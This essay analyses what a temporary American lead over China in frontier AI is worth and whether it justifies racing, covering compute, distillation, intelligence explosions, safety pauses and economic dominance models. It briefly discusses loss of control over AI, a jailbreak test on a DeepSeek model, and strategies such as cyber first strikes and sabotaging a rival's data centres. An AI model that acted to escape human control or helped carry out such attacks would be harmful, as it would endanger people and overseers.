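# What a temporary lead in frontier AI is worth, and what that implies for racing

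## What a lead in AI is and why its worth is disputed

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time, usually some months, between when one side reaches a capability and when its rival does. The United States has such a lead over China. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, backed by about seven times China's computing capacity. American officials of both parties have made keeping the lead a policy goal. It is hard to see what the leader gains if its rival will have the same capability within a year. The lead's value depends on what can happen in the months between and how much of it lasts.

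### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train such models and run them for users. Discussion of who is ahead often concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Hass (2026) asked two specialists about it in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave roughly the definition above. David Edelman, a former White House official, said that no memo would announce AGI's arrival and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an ongoing contest for advantage with no finish line. If there is no finish line, people who value a lead need to explain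 what benefits it brings.

*Catch-up* means that a follower reaches a capability the leader already has, through its own research, copying, theft or purchase. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the progress Chinese laboratories owe to their own compute, talent and data from the progress they owe to the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability cheaply. A follower that relies on distillation advances partly because the leader does, so it would slow down if the leader did. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore care less about the present gap than about what it would become if American companies slowed down.

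A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit of being first that a later arrival with the same capability does not get. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a *decisive strategic advantage*, technological superiority great enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase but often mean the same thing. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

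### Four different leads

A "lead in AI" can mean a lead in model quality, compute, adoption or military use. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

The United States leads in AI models. An American model has ranked first at every point since 2023 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. But a single index simplifies the ranking. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, some of them among the strongest of their type, such as ByteDance's video generator Seedance. Gul suggests that perhaps no single Chinese firm will ever overtake the Americans in every area, while several pass them in one specialty each.

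The United States leads China by far more in compute than in models. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the compute lead at about nine to one and measures it in years, while the models are only months apart. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this is partly because no single developer has a whole country's chips. It estimates that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, against barely 1 percent for China's DeepSeek. If China pooled its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up or even take the lead. Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but it may do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research divides imperfectly among parallel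 workers. Even so, losing compute can slow a developer considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing access.

Compute also runs the finished models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likens AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the chips available. Parrack gives an example in which China and America have equally good models, but China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If China puts half of its compute into research and an American project matches that amount, America has 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that there is useful work for the remaining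 chips to do.

Whether they do depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use across an economy or a military, as distinct from its invention. China is strong at diffusion. Chan describes its leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care less about who builds the most capable model. Chan also expects faster progress in China on robots and other physical AI, because China has the largest manufacturing industry and the most extensive supply of robot parts. Abroad, China competes by offering cheap *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Edelman says American firms privately admit to using them because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, reports that businesses still adopt them less than the closed frontier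 models. Both can be true if businesses are using the Chinese models for easier work.

Analysts disagree about how quickly a military can put new AI models to use. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warns that the United States could win at the frontier and still fall behind because its armed forces and spy agencies absorb new models too slowly. He fears a repeat of what happened with the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany learned to use in the Second. The Modern War Institute at West Point says that turning a general model into a tool for logistics or target recognition also takes sustained compute on the user's side. Anthropic expects much less friction, and thinks a government in control of a new model could field a new capability in weeks. A lead of some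 months is worth almost nothing to a military that needs years to absorb a model, but one that needs only weeks would have the new capability to itself for most of that time.

### Five ways a lead could be valuable

The most ambitious claim is that the lead never ends. This requires either that progress feed on itself or that the leader use its time ahead to stop the follower. Progress would feed on itself in an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. A constant gap in time would then become a widening gap in ability. If progress became three times as fast, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as an eighteen-month lead did before. Anthropic expects a milder version, in which more compute yields better algorithms and better algorithms yield a durable lead. The follower must also be unable to copy the leader.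 Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* treats the pace of progress and the ease of imitation as separate uncertainties, and a permanent lead requires both to favor the leader. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights. Mateusz adds that a decisive advantage might be possible in principle but unattainable for any country that tried to get it now.

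A more modest possibility is that a lead might leave some advantage behind after it ends. Customers may have built their business on the leader's product, or an international standard may include the leader's designs. Edelman gives the example of 5G, the mobile network technology. The United States rolled it out on a large scale but still ended up relying on foreign hardware, because others had done better at standards and manufacturing. These gains last only if switching stays costly once an equal or cheaper product arrives. The firms Edelman describes, which chose Chinese models on price, suggest that switching may not be costly at all for undemanding work.

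A lead also gives the leader time to understand the technology, make it safe and prepare defences. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that such time has only recently become useful. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models show the failures that matter, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The time helps only if somebody does that work. *Spending the lead* means slowing down while ahead to work on safety or defence before rivals catch up, so a leader that puts every month into the next model is not spending its lead. Buchanan, who defends the chip controls as a way to gain time, told ChinaTalk that a country that fails to use the time gets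 "zero points". Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, so the United States could not get the year or two Amodei has in mind by spending its lead alone. China would have to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it had less to copy.

The benefit most central to Anthropic's case is influence over norms. Anthropic holds that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone, and that talks with China on safety go best when the American advantage is large. For both claims to hold, others must have a reason to adopt the leader's rules, such as wanting access to its models, and the follower must respond to being behind by bargaining, when it could as easily respond by trying harder to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers some evidence from companies. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they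 turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those firms almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. This is one executive's account of companies that hire from the same pool of people, and it applies poorly to a foreign government.

The last possibility is that a lead only delays the rival from getting the same capability. That delay is worth something whenever the capability would be dangerous in the rival's hands, and it can matter a good deal. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one, and Chan agrees that this would have been a bad situation. The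 benefit of the delay ends when the rival catches up, unless defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities by then.

A country has to divide the time its lead gives it among these benefits. Slowing down to study its models shrinks the lead it could use in bargaining, while racing to make the lead permanent leaves little time for study. Parrack thinks this trade-off is less severe than it looks. With nine times China's compute, the United States could match Chinese research using a fraction of its chips and put the rest into safety, security and ordinary use. That depends on the chip controls holding, and on China not pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

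### Why the answer bears on racing

*Racing* means developing or deploying AI faster than one would otherwise choose, for fear that a rival will do so first. A company that hurries only because customers are waiting is not racing in this sense. Racing reduces the *safety margin*, meaning the time, testing and restraint that protect against harm from a new system.

A lead can increase haste or reduce it. If being first brings a large prize, everyone has a reason to hurry, including the leader, who could lose the prize to a late sprint. Mateusz argues that, in the extreme case, China might attack first if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. But a large lead over the nearest rival leaves time for caution. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on testing and still arrive first, which is impossible with a lead of two weeks. Anthropic makes this second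 argument, saying that in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks and governments would grow reluctant to regulate. Amodei had made the same case to ChinaTalk in February 2025, when he said the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct".

Measures to lengthen a lead can also signal to rivals how valuable it is. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz interprets the evidence as showing that China's leaders are interested in particular applications of AI but have no settled aim of dominating the world through it. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could therefore create the race it was meant to win. On that view, a longer lead might leave both sides more rushed than before.

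The worth of a lead also depends on whether a country or a company holds it. Companies train frontier models, and the lead that matters to each is the one over its closest competitor. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. A national lead of seven months gives none of the three much room for caution if the other two are a few weeks behind. Amodei concedes that although the leading company has more influence over the others' safety practices, being ahead also accelerates the field.

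### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the case on either side is argument, which can identify the assumptions people disagree about but rarely settles them. For example, theories of runaway progress describe what would follow if AI sped up its own development, but cannot establish that it will. Some of the people arguing also have a stake. Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't prove them wrong.

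The outcomes of historical cases are known, but there are few such cases, and in all of them people did most of the research, which may not stay true of AI. Benchmarks can show when each side's released models reached a given score, but they don't cover what laboratories keep private or measure what a month's lead is worth. Mathematical models of races show which assumptions make a lead safer or more dangerous, but not which of those assumptions are true. In experiments and policy exercises, researchers can watch people choose between speed and caution, but the researchers invented the stakes. The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct evidence. However, most of the record comes from the companies and officials whose conduct is at issue, and nobody can observe what they would have done with a longer or shorter lead.

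## Arguments for seeking a temporary lead and against racing for one

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI usually want the lead for the influence or the time it would give the country. President Kennedy (1962) made the influence argument about space in *The Space Challenge*, a speech at Rice University. He said that space science has no conscience of its own, that people would determine whether it did good or harm, and that Americans could help decide "only if the United States occupies a position of pre-eminence". Ben Buchanan applied this argument to AI in March 2025, two months after leaving the Biden White House.

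Kennedy assumed that space exploration would go ahead whether or not the United States joined in, so holding back would give up influence without stopping it. Buchanan's argument depends on the same assumption about AI. Kennedy was less clear about what pre-eminence meant. He said in the same speech that the country was behind in crewed flight and would stay behind for some time, but that it had built about 40 of the roughly 45 satellites put into orbit over the previous 19 months. He did not explain which kind of lead gives a country influence, and the same question arises when a country is ahead in AI models but behind in robots.

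*Against the new space race* objects that comparing AI to the space race makes technology look like a zero-sum contest and pressures governments to regulate less. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that the space race had a clear finish, a flag on the Moon, and AI has none, so nobody can win the AI race for good. Someone who shares Kennedy's view can answer that the lead only has to last until governments have written the rules, provided those rules are hard to change afterwards.

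### Time, and what to do with it

Buchanan's later argument relies less on influence. In the ChinaTalk interview he defended the compute lead as a way to gain time, but said it would be worth nothing if the country wasted that time. He divided the competition with China into three parts: building the best models, spreading them through world markets, and using them for national security. Compute helps most with the first. Buchanan would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but he would not advise it to give up pre-eminence in AI either. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, added that a rival who is losing on models can respond in other ways, such as flying drones into data centres.

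Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which a temporary lead gives people time they can use. Buchanan reasons that if programmers had a tool that found every flaw in their code, they would run it before releasing anything, and attackers would have much less to work with. Before then, old software will be exposed during a long transition, when it matters who has the tool first. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed after a rival builds an equivalent model. This is about the strongest case for a short lead, because the benefit lasts and Anthropic did not have to slow down to provide it. However, software that nobody maintains gains nothing from the head start. Buchanan discloses in the interview that he advises Anthropic, among other companies.

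A lead could also give developers time to make the AI itself safe. The best-known version of this argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects an intelligence explosion, during which AI systems would improve faster than people could check them. A developer might then need to stop for six months to get better assurances of safety, or move a large part of its compute from making models more capable to making them reliable. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would leave time for this, but that a country only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly rush through the intelligence explosion. Using the time for safety would shorten the lead, which he calls "cashing in" parts of it.

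Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to act. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), developers might have ten years for safety work. If the US government alone secures the time (Plan B), they have one to three years. If only the leading company cares (Plan C), it has just its own lead of perhaps two to nine months, and Greenblatt expects it to use that time to hand the work over to AI systems in a quick and possibly "janky" way. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with a limited share of the compute. The time available for safety work therefore depends at least as much on who wants to use it as on how far ahead anyone is.

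Aschenbrenner rejects Greenblatt's best case. He argues that a treaty on AI would be unstable because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage in a few months. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building a few more would not have changed the balance. But if a few months are decisive, giving up six of them to study safety is also a very large sacrifice, and a rival who sees the leader pause has a strong reason to speed up. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem only by assuming a lead of about two years, and current estimates are well under one. He also warned that China could steal what it needed, since an insider could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long phone call. By his own account, then, securing the laboratories matters more to the lead than developing AI faster.

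### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic published its *2028* paper in May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China (ThePrint, *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028*, 2026). Anthropic wants democracies to lead because it expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules. It also fears that powerful AI would let authoritarian governments watch and punish people without the human enforcers they have always needed. It estimates that American models are ahead by "at least several months", but calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". It thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, Chinese use of chips held overseas, and distillation.

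With such a lead, Anthropic writes, American laboratories could release a model with a major new ability in 2028 and China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use the interval to set norms, and other countries would want to join the side with the better technology, which would make the coalition stronger. Anthropic also expects the lead to improve America's position in talks with Beijing and to relieve the pressure on developers to skip safety checks.

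Anthropic supports the point about safety with evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. These numbers are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that American laboratories would become more careful if China fell further behind. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States.

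Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, responded to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is that the more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied took decades to affect national power. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same course, an 18-month lead in 2028 will have very little effect, and the harms of chip controls, such as pushing China to build its own industry, will have time to exceed the benefits. Ding also notes that at the start of 2025 Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028.

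One reader commented on Ding's article that he hardly considers the possibility of AI helping to improve itself very quickly. The complaint is fair, and the Firefox result supports it, since the browser's developers needed no new factories or doctrine to use the model and made more than a year's worth of repairs in a month. Ding's history is a better guide to military logistics than to software, but it does mean that Anthropic's claim that a government could field new military capabilities in weeks needs a separate defense for each use.

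Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendations, which would hamper Chinese competitors and have the government promote American AI abroad. Ding adds that many of the people best placed to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or would like to. The paper's untested claims, such as the claim that a large lead makes talks on safety go better, are therefore a poor basis for policy without independent support.

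### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen supposes that America races and, as supporters of racing hope, reaches AGI a year or two before China, which then starts a national emergency programme to catch up. He asks what the United States would do with its lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking or threaten them with air strikes, buy China off by sharing or licensing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast economic growth before the Chinese systems arrive. Branwen suspects that most supporters of racing have not chosen among these options and would not be willing to carry out the ones that would work. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't help, because it would probably propose one of the same options.

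Branwen also asks who "you" are. Most people who argue for winning the race would not be the ones deciding what to do afterwards. Governments under pressure tend to choose an easier stopgap over someone else's careful exit plan.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could not win. But a rival that expects to catch up in a year would not believe that, so the offer works only if the lead is no longer temporary. Whether a lead can become permanent is a separate question. Arbel and Tokson also think that a military lead in AI would last only if the leader conquered its rival, destroyed its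 ability to do AI research, or threatened it with annihilation, and they want anyone considering this to say so publicly.

A better reply to Branwen is to argue for a temporary lead without relying on the idea of winning. A year spent repairing vulnerable software, or finding out whether current methods of controlling AI work, has a specific purpose and does not require preventing China from getting the same capability when the year ends. There are few such uses, and each is limited. They justify keeping an existing lead more easily than they justify a crash programme to get one, because a crash programme uses up the staff and chips that the safety work would need.

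### The "entente" and the suicide race

*The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, criticizes a strategy that Amodei had called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. It is meant to grow until even its main adversaries are better off giving up the competition.

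Tegmark thinks the race to AGI would end in disaster for everyone, and calls it a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but in this race both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners. His argument depends on his estimate that nobody will solve the control problem in time. To support this estimate, he cites his group's work on the problem since 2017 and the absence of any published plan with quantitative limits on the risk, like those regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

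The best reply in the discussion below Tegmark's essay is that he gives too little weight to the harms racing might prevent. Somebody who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship might accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid it. The disagreement is about how much added risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to make a rival's victory less likely. For a person who considers a rival's victory half as bad as losing control, racing makes sense only if it cuts the chance of that victory by more than two percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of losing control. Tegmark believes that racing adds a great deal to the risk of losing control and that the machines would mostly end up in control whichever side won, so he would reject racing under almost any weighting of the two outcomes. Amodei's strategy makes sense only if the added risk is small. *AI as a Trojan horse race*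 (Grace, 2026) makes a related point about the word "race": competitors' hurrying does not show that hurrying is good for them, even if they are completely selfish.

Tegmark's alternative is for each country to push ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and to forbid AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. He thinks governments would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and would later harmonise them to make trade easier. The analogy is weak in one respect. A country that approves a bad drug mainly harms its own patients, whereas one that builds AGI and keeps control of it could gain an enormous advantage over others. A government would therefore hold back out of self-interest only if it shared Tegmark's pessimism about control.

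The two camps have moved closer together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September 2026 and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. Amodei and Tegmark now both want to slow down, but they disagree about whether the United States needs to be well ahead of China first.

### Whether belief in a race causes one

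Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the narrative that countries are racing from an actual race, and warned that either could lead people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In *Killer Apps* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019), Paul Scharre argued that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than everyone perceiving a race and rushing out unsafe systems. His argument relied only on failures of ordinary, badly tested software, and he dismissed machines escaping control as science fiction.

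Arbel and Tokson describe how the belief could become self-fulfilling. One country invests more in AI because it thinks the other is racing. The other takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds, which looks like proof that the first country was right. They also give examples of officials using the race to argue that safety should wait. One is an order from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, about bringing AI into military systems, which said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general pattern, in which officials and companies invoke national security to argue against rules at home.

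It's harder to tell how much of this the belief caused. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. People who already wanted less regulation would have found another argument for it, and Arbel and Tokson themselves acknowledge that the race may be a convenient excuse for some laboratories.

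Supporters of a lead can also argue that the rivalry is real and would continue if Americans stopped talking about it. As Scharre noted, China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But that goal is different from rushing to build superintelligence, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on doing so. If they are right, the United States still has something to lose by convincing China that the contest is winner-takes-all. Scharre's warning holds even if they are wrong, because two countries in a real race can make it worse by exaggerating what the winner gets.

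### Whether a leader could really slow down

Every safety argument for a lead relies on some form of "get ahead, then slow down". This requires the leader to know roughly how far ahead it is. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, a twofold range.

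The time available for a pause is longer than the lead, however. The same forecasters think that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a simple formula that explains the difference. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a rate *a*, and partly by picking up the leader's knowledge, at a rate *d* multiplied by the size of the gap *G*. At its present speed it would cover the gap in *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months, which is the lead as people normally measure it. But when the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. Catching up then takes

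ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d* months.

With a lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the formula implies that about four-fifths of the follower's current speed comes from the leader, which is a large share. If the true share is smaller, the rival would be ahead by the end of the planned pause.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a rule under which a leading company might race until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rule is sensible if the company can observe its rival's progress. If it can't, it must either guess or plan for the shortest plausible lead, and a cautious company that plans for four months when it has eight wastes half of its time. Poor information therefore makes a lead less valuable for safety, but not worthless. The leader must also judge how much the pause is achieving,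 and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a regulator has to commit before it knows how productive safety research will be.

A harder problem is whether the leader would want to stop. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), and a government that believes this has little reason to give up a lead it has just won. The companies say they can't stop alone. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was still racing in September, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was by then calling the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the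 AI race*, 2026).

Anthropic's best answer is that a government level with its rival will be even less willing to restrain its companies than one that is ahead. That seems right. A rule that bound every American laboratory would remove each one's fear of losing ground to the others, and the United States could keep the rule without falling behind China as long as its lead was large enough. But the government would still have to pass the rule, and the lead would add little safety if Washington treated every extra month as a reason to go faster.

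Finally, trying to get ahead may bring the rival closer. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. A rival might also respond to a race by putting more into its own research. In the formula above, a follower that doubled its research would take about 8 months, instead of 12, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

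How the leader gets its lead therefore matters. Developing faster gives the rival more to copy and a reason to hurry. Protecting secrets and preventing distillation lengthen the lead at any speed of development, and give the rival less cause for alarm. Withholding chips also slows the follower, but Ding points out that chip controls make it harder to get China's cooperation, which governments will need if they later want to verify an agreement with monitoring devices built into chips. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore prefer better security to faster development, and "racing for a lead" is a poor description of that policy.

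### Being ahead or having something to trade

Kennedy and Anthropic both link influence over norms to being ahead. In the more detailed versions of the argument, the leader also offers other countries something. Amodei describes a coalition that shares the benefits of AI with countries that join, and Aschenbrenner describes the United States sharing them with China. Tegmark expects standards to spread because companies want permission to sell abroad. That would give influence to any country with a large market, even if another country has the best model.

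A temporary lead can win only limited concessions in such a trade. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and offers China access to its best models in return for agreeing to safety rules. China can accept, or wait a year and have equivalent models with no conditions. It should concede no more than a year's early access is worth to it, and once it has caught up, it has no reason to keep following the rules unless they suit it anyway. How much third countries will concede depends on what else they can buy. Ding mentions that Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot. A government that can do the same has little need to accept American conditions for ordinary uses of AI, though it may still want the best model for defending its networks.

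A leading country can offer to slow down, which a country far behind cannot. Rivals who fear being left behind would value that offer highly if they could verify the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, bases his plan on this kind of offer. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, the United States and China would agree to forbid a rapid intelligence explosion, open their main training data centres to inspection, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the computing capacity built since it began, possibly using switches that each side held over the other's machines. The United States would trade away its lead under this plan, and a larger initial lead would let it ask for more in return.

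## Theories of how a temporary lead could become permanent

The United States would have less reason to trade away its lead if that lead could become permanent. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT, many people in American policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. There are four main accounts of how that could happen. The leader's AI might speed up its own development, produce a weapon that settles the contest at once, or make the leader's economy outgrow all others. Or the leader might use its time ahead to stop the follower from catching up.

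### An intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would speed up the next, so a lead of the same length would represent more and more progress. Suppose the follower stays six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every 2 months, the leader is three doublings ahead, or 8 times as capable.

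Such fast doublings are conceivable if AI takes over the research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), starts from an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling a developer's compute about every six months. Automated research could shorten that doubling time to one or two months. If it were one month, a six-month lead in software would be equivalent to having 64 times as much compute.

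Even a factor of 8 might not be enough to win. Arbel and Tokson point out that returns in AI are log-linear, so each doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of performance. If the factor of 8 is in effective compute, it amounts to only three doublings, which is the progress the field would make in three years at one doubling a year.

The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's also stops growing unless progress keeps accelerating. If capability doubles every two months, a leader six months ahead stays 8 times ahead. If the leader runs short of chips or ideas and stops improving, the follower can catch up in six months. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to cause such a stall. An intelligence explosion would therefore make a lead much larger for a while, but the leader would have to use that lead before the explosion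 ended.

The follower might also catch up by copying the leader. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one defender of the theory replied that leaks and spying happen at "ordinary human pace", while an intelligence explosion does not, and that the leader would also become much harder to hack. This is a good answer if the follower has to learn a method and rebuild it, which takes months, but a weaker one if the follower can steal a finished model. The same commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or "months maybe", provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

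### A sudden weapon, or an attack on the follower

A leader could make its advantage last by using it once, at the right moment. Mitre (2025) calls the means of doing so a "wonder weapon" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to the US Senate based on a paper with Joel Predd. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to strike back online. The attacker would need to be ahead only until the strike, but it would have to find flaws faster than the follower could repair them.

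Mitre's strike would disable the enemy's cyber forces but not its missiles. Networks can also recover, so the attacker would have to prevent the victim from rebuilding them. Mitre adds that, historically, being able to adopt a military technology has mattered more than being first to invent it.

The leader could also attack the follower's AI programme directly by hacking data centres, corrupting training runs, cutting off chip supplies, or threatening force unless the work stops. This would lengthen the lead without improving the leader's own AI. But a single attack would only cause a delay, and the victim would then hide and protect its data centres. Arbel and Tokson think that ending a rival's ability to do AI research would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring. The leader would have to keep this up indefinitely against a country with strong reasons to retaliate.

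The follower can attack too. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that great powers would sabotage a rival's data centres before it could finish a superintelligence. Secrecy might not protect the leader. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that energy use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal a project of this size.

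### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma's report tries to work out in detail when a head start fades and when it reinforces itself. It describes two economies, a leader and a follower, which produce goods with capital, people and AI that can do any job a person can. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it. The gaps in quality and deployment multiply each other's effect on income. If the leader's technology is twice as good and its workforce, counting AI, is effectively three times as large, its income will be about 3.5 times the follower's at first and six times once investment has caught up.

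Copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment all shrink these gaps. Three feedback loops can widen them:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up AI research.
- **Development flywheel:** wide deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI gets deployed more widely.
- **Hardware reinvestment:** the leader spends its AI income on more chips, which let it deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn more.

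Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for cases where feedback loops widen the gaps between leader and follower by themselves, so that nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time to matter.

The flywheel is the easiest loop to write down. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in deployment, both as logarithms. Once the head start is over, and while hardware is plentiful, Sytsma's equations come to

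yearly change in *x* = *bz* − *cx*

yearly change in *z* = *rx* − *sz*

Here *b* is how much deployment improves the technology, *r* is how much better technology increases deployment, and *c* and *s* are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. When *c* and *s* are positive, the lead fades if *br* is smaller than *cs* and grows without limit if *br* is larger. Suppose *c* and *s* are both 0.2, so that *cs* is 0.04. If *b* and *r* are both 0.1, *br* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's examples, *br* is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing. In an intelligence explosion *c* is negative, so the gap in quality widens even without deployment.

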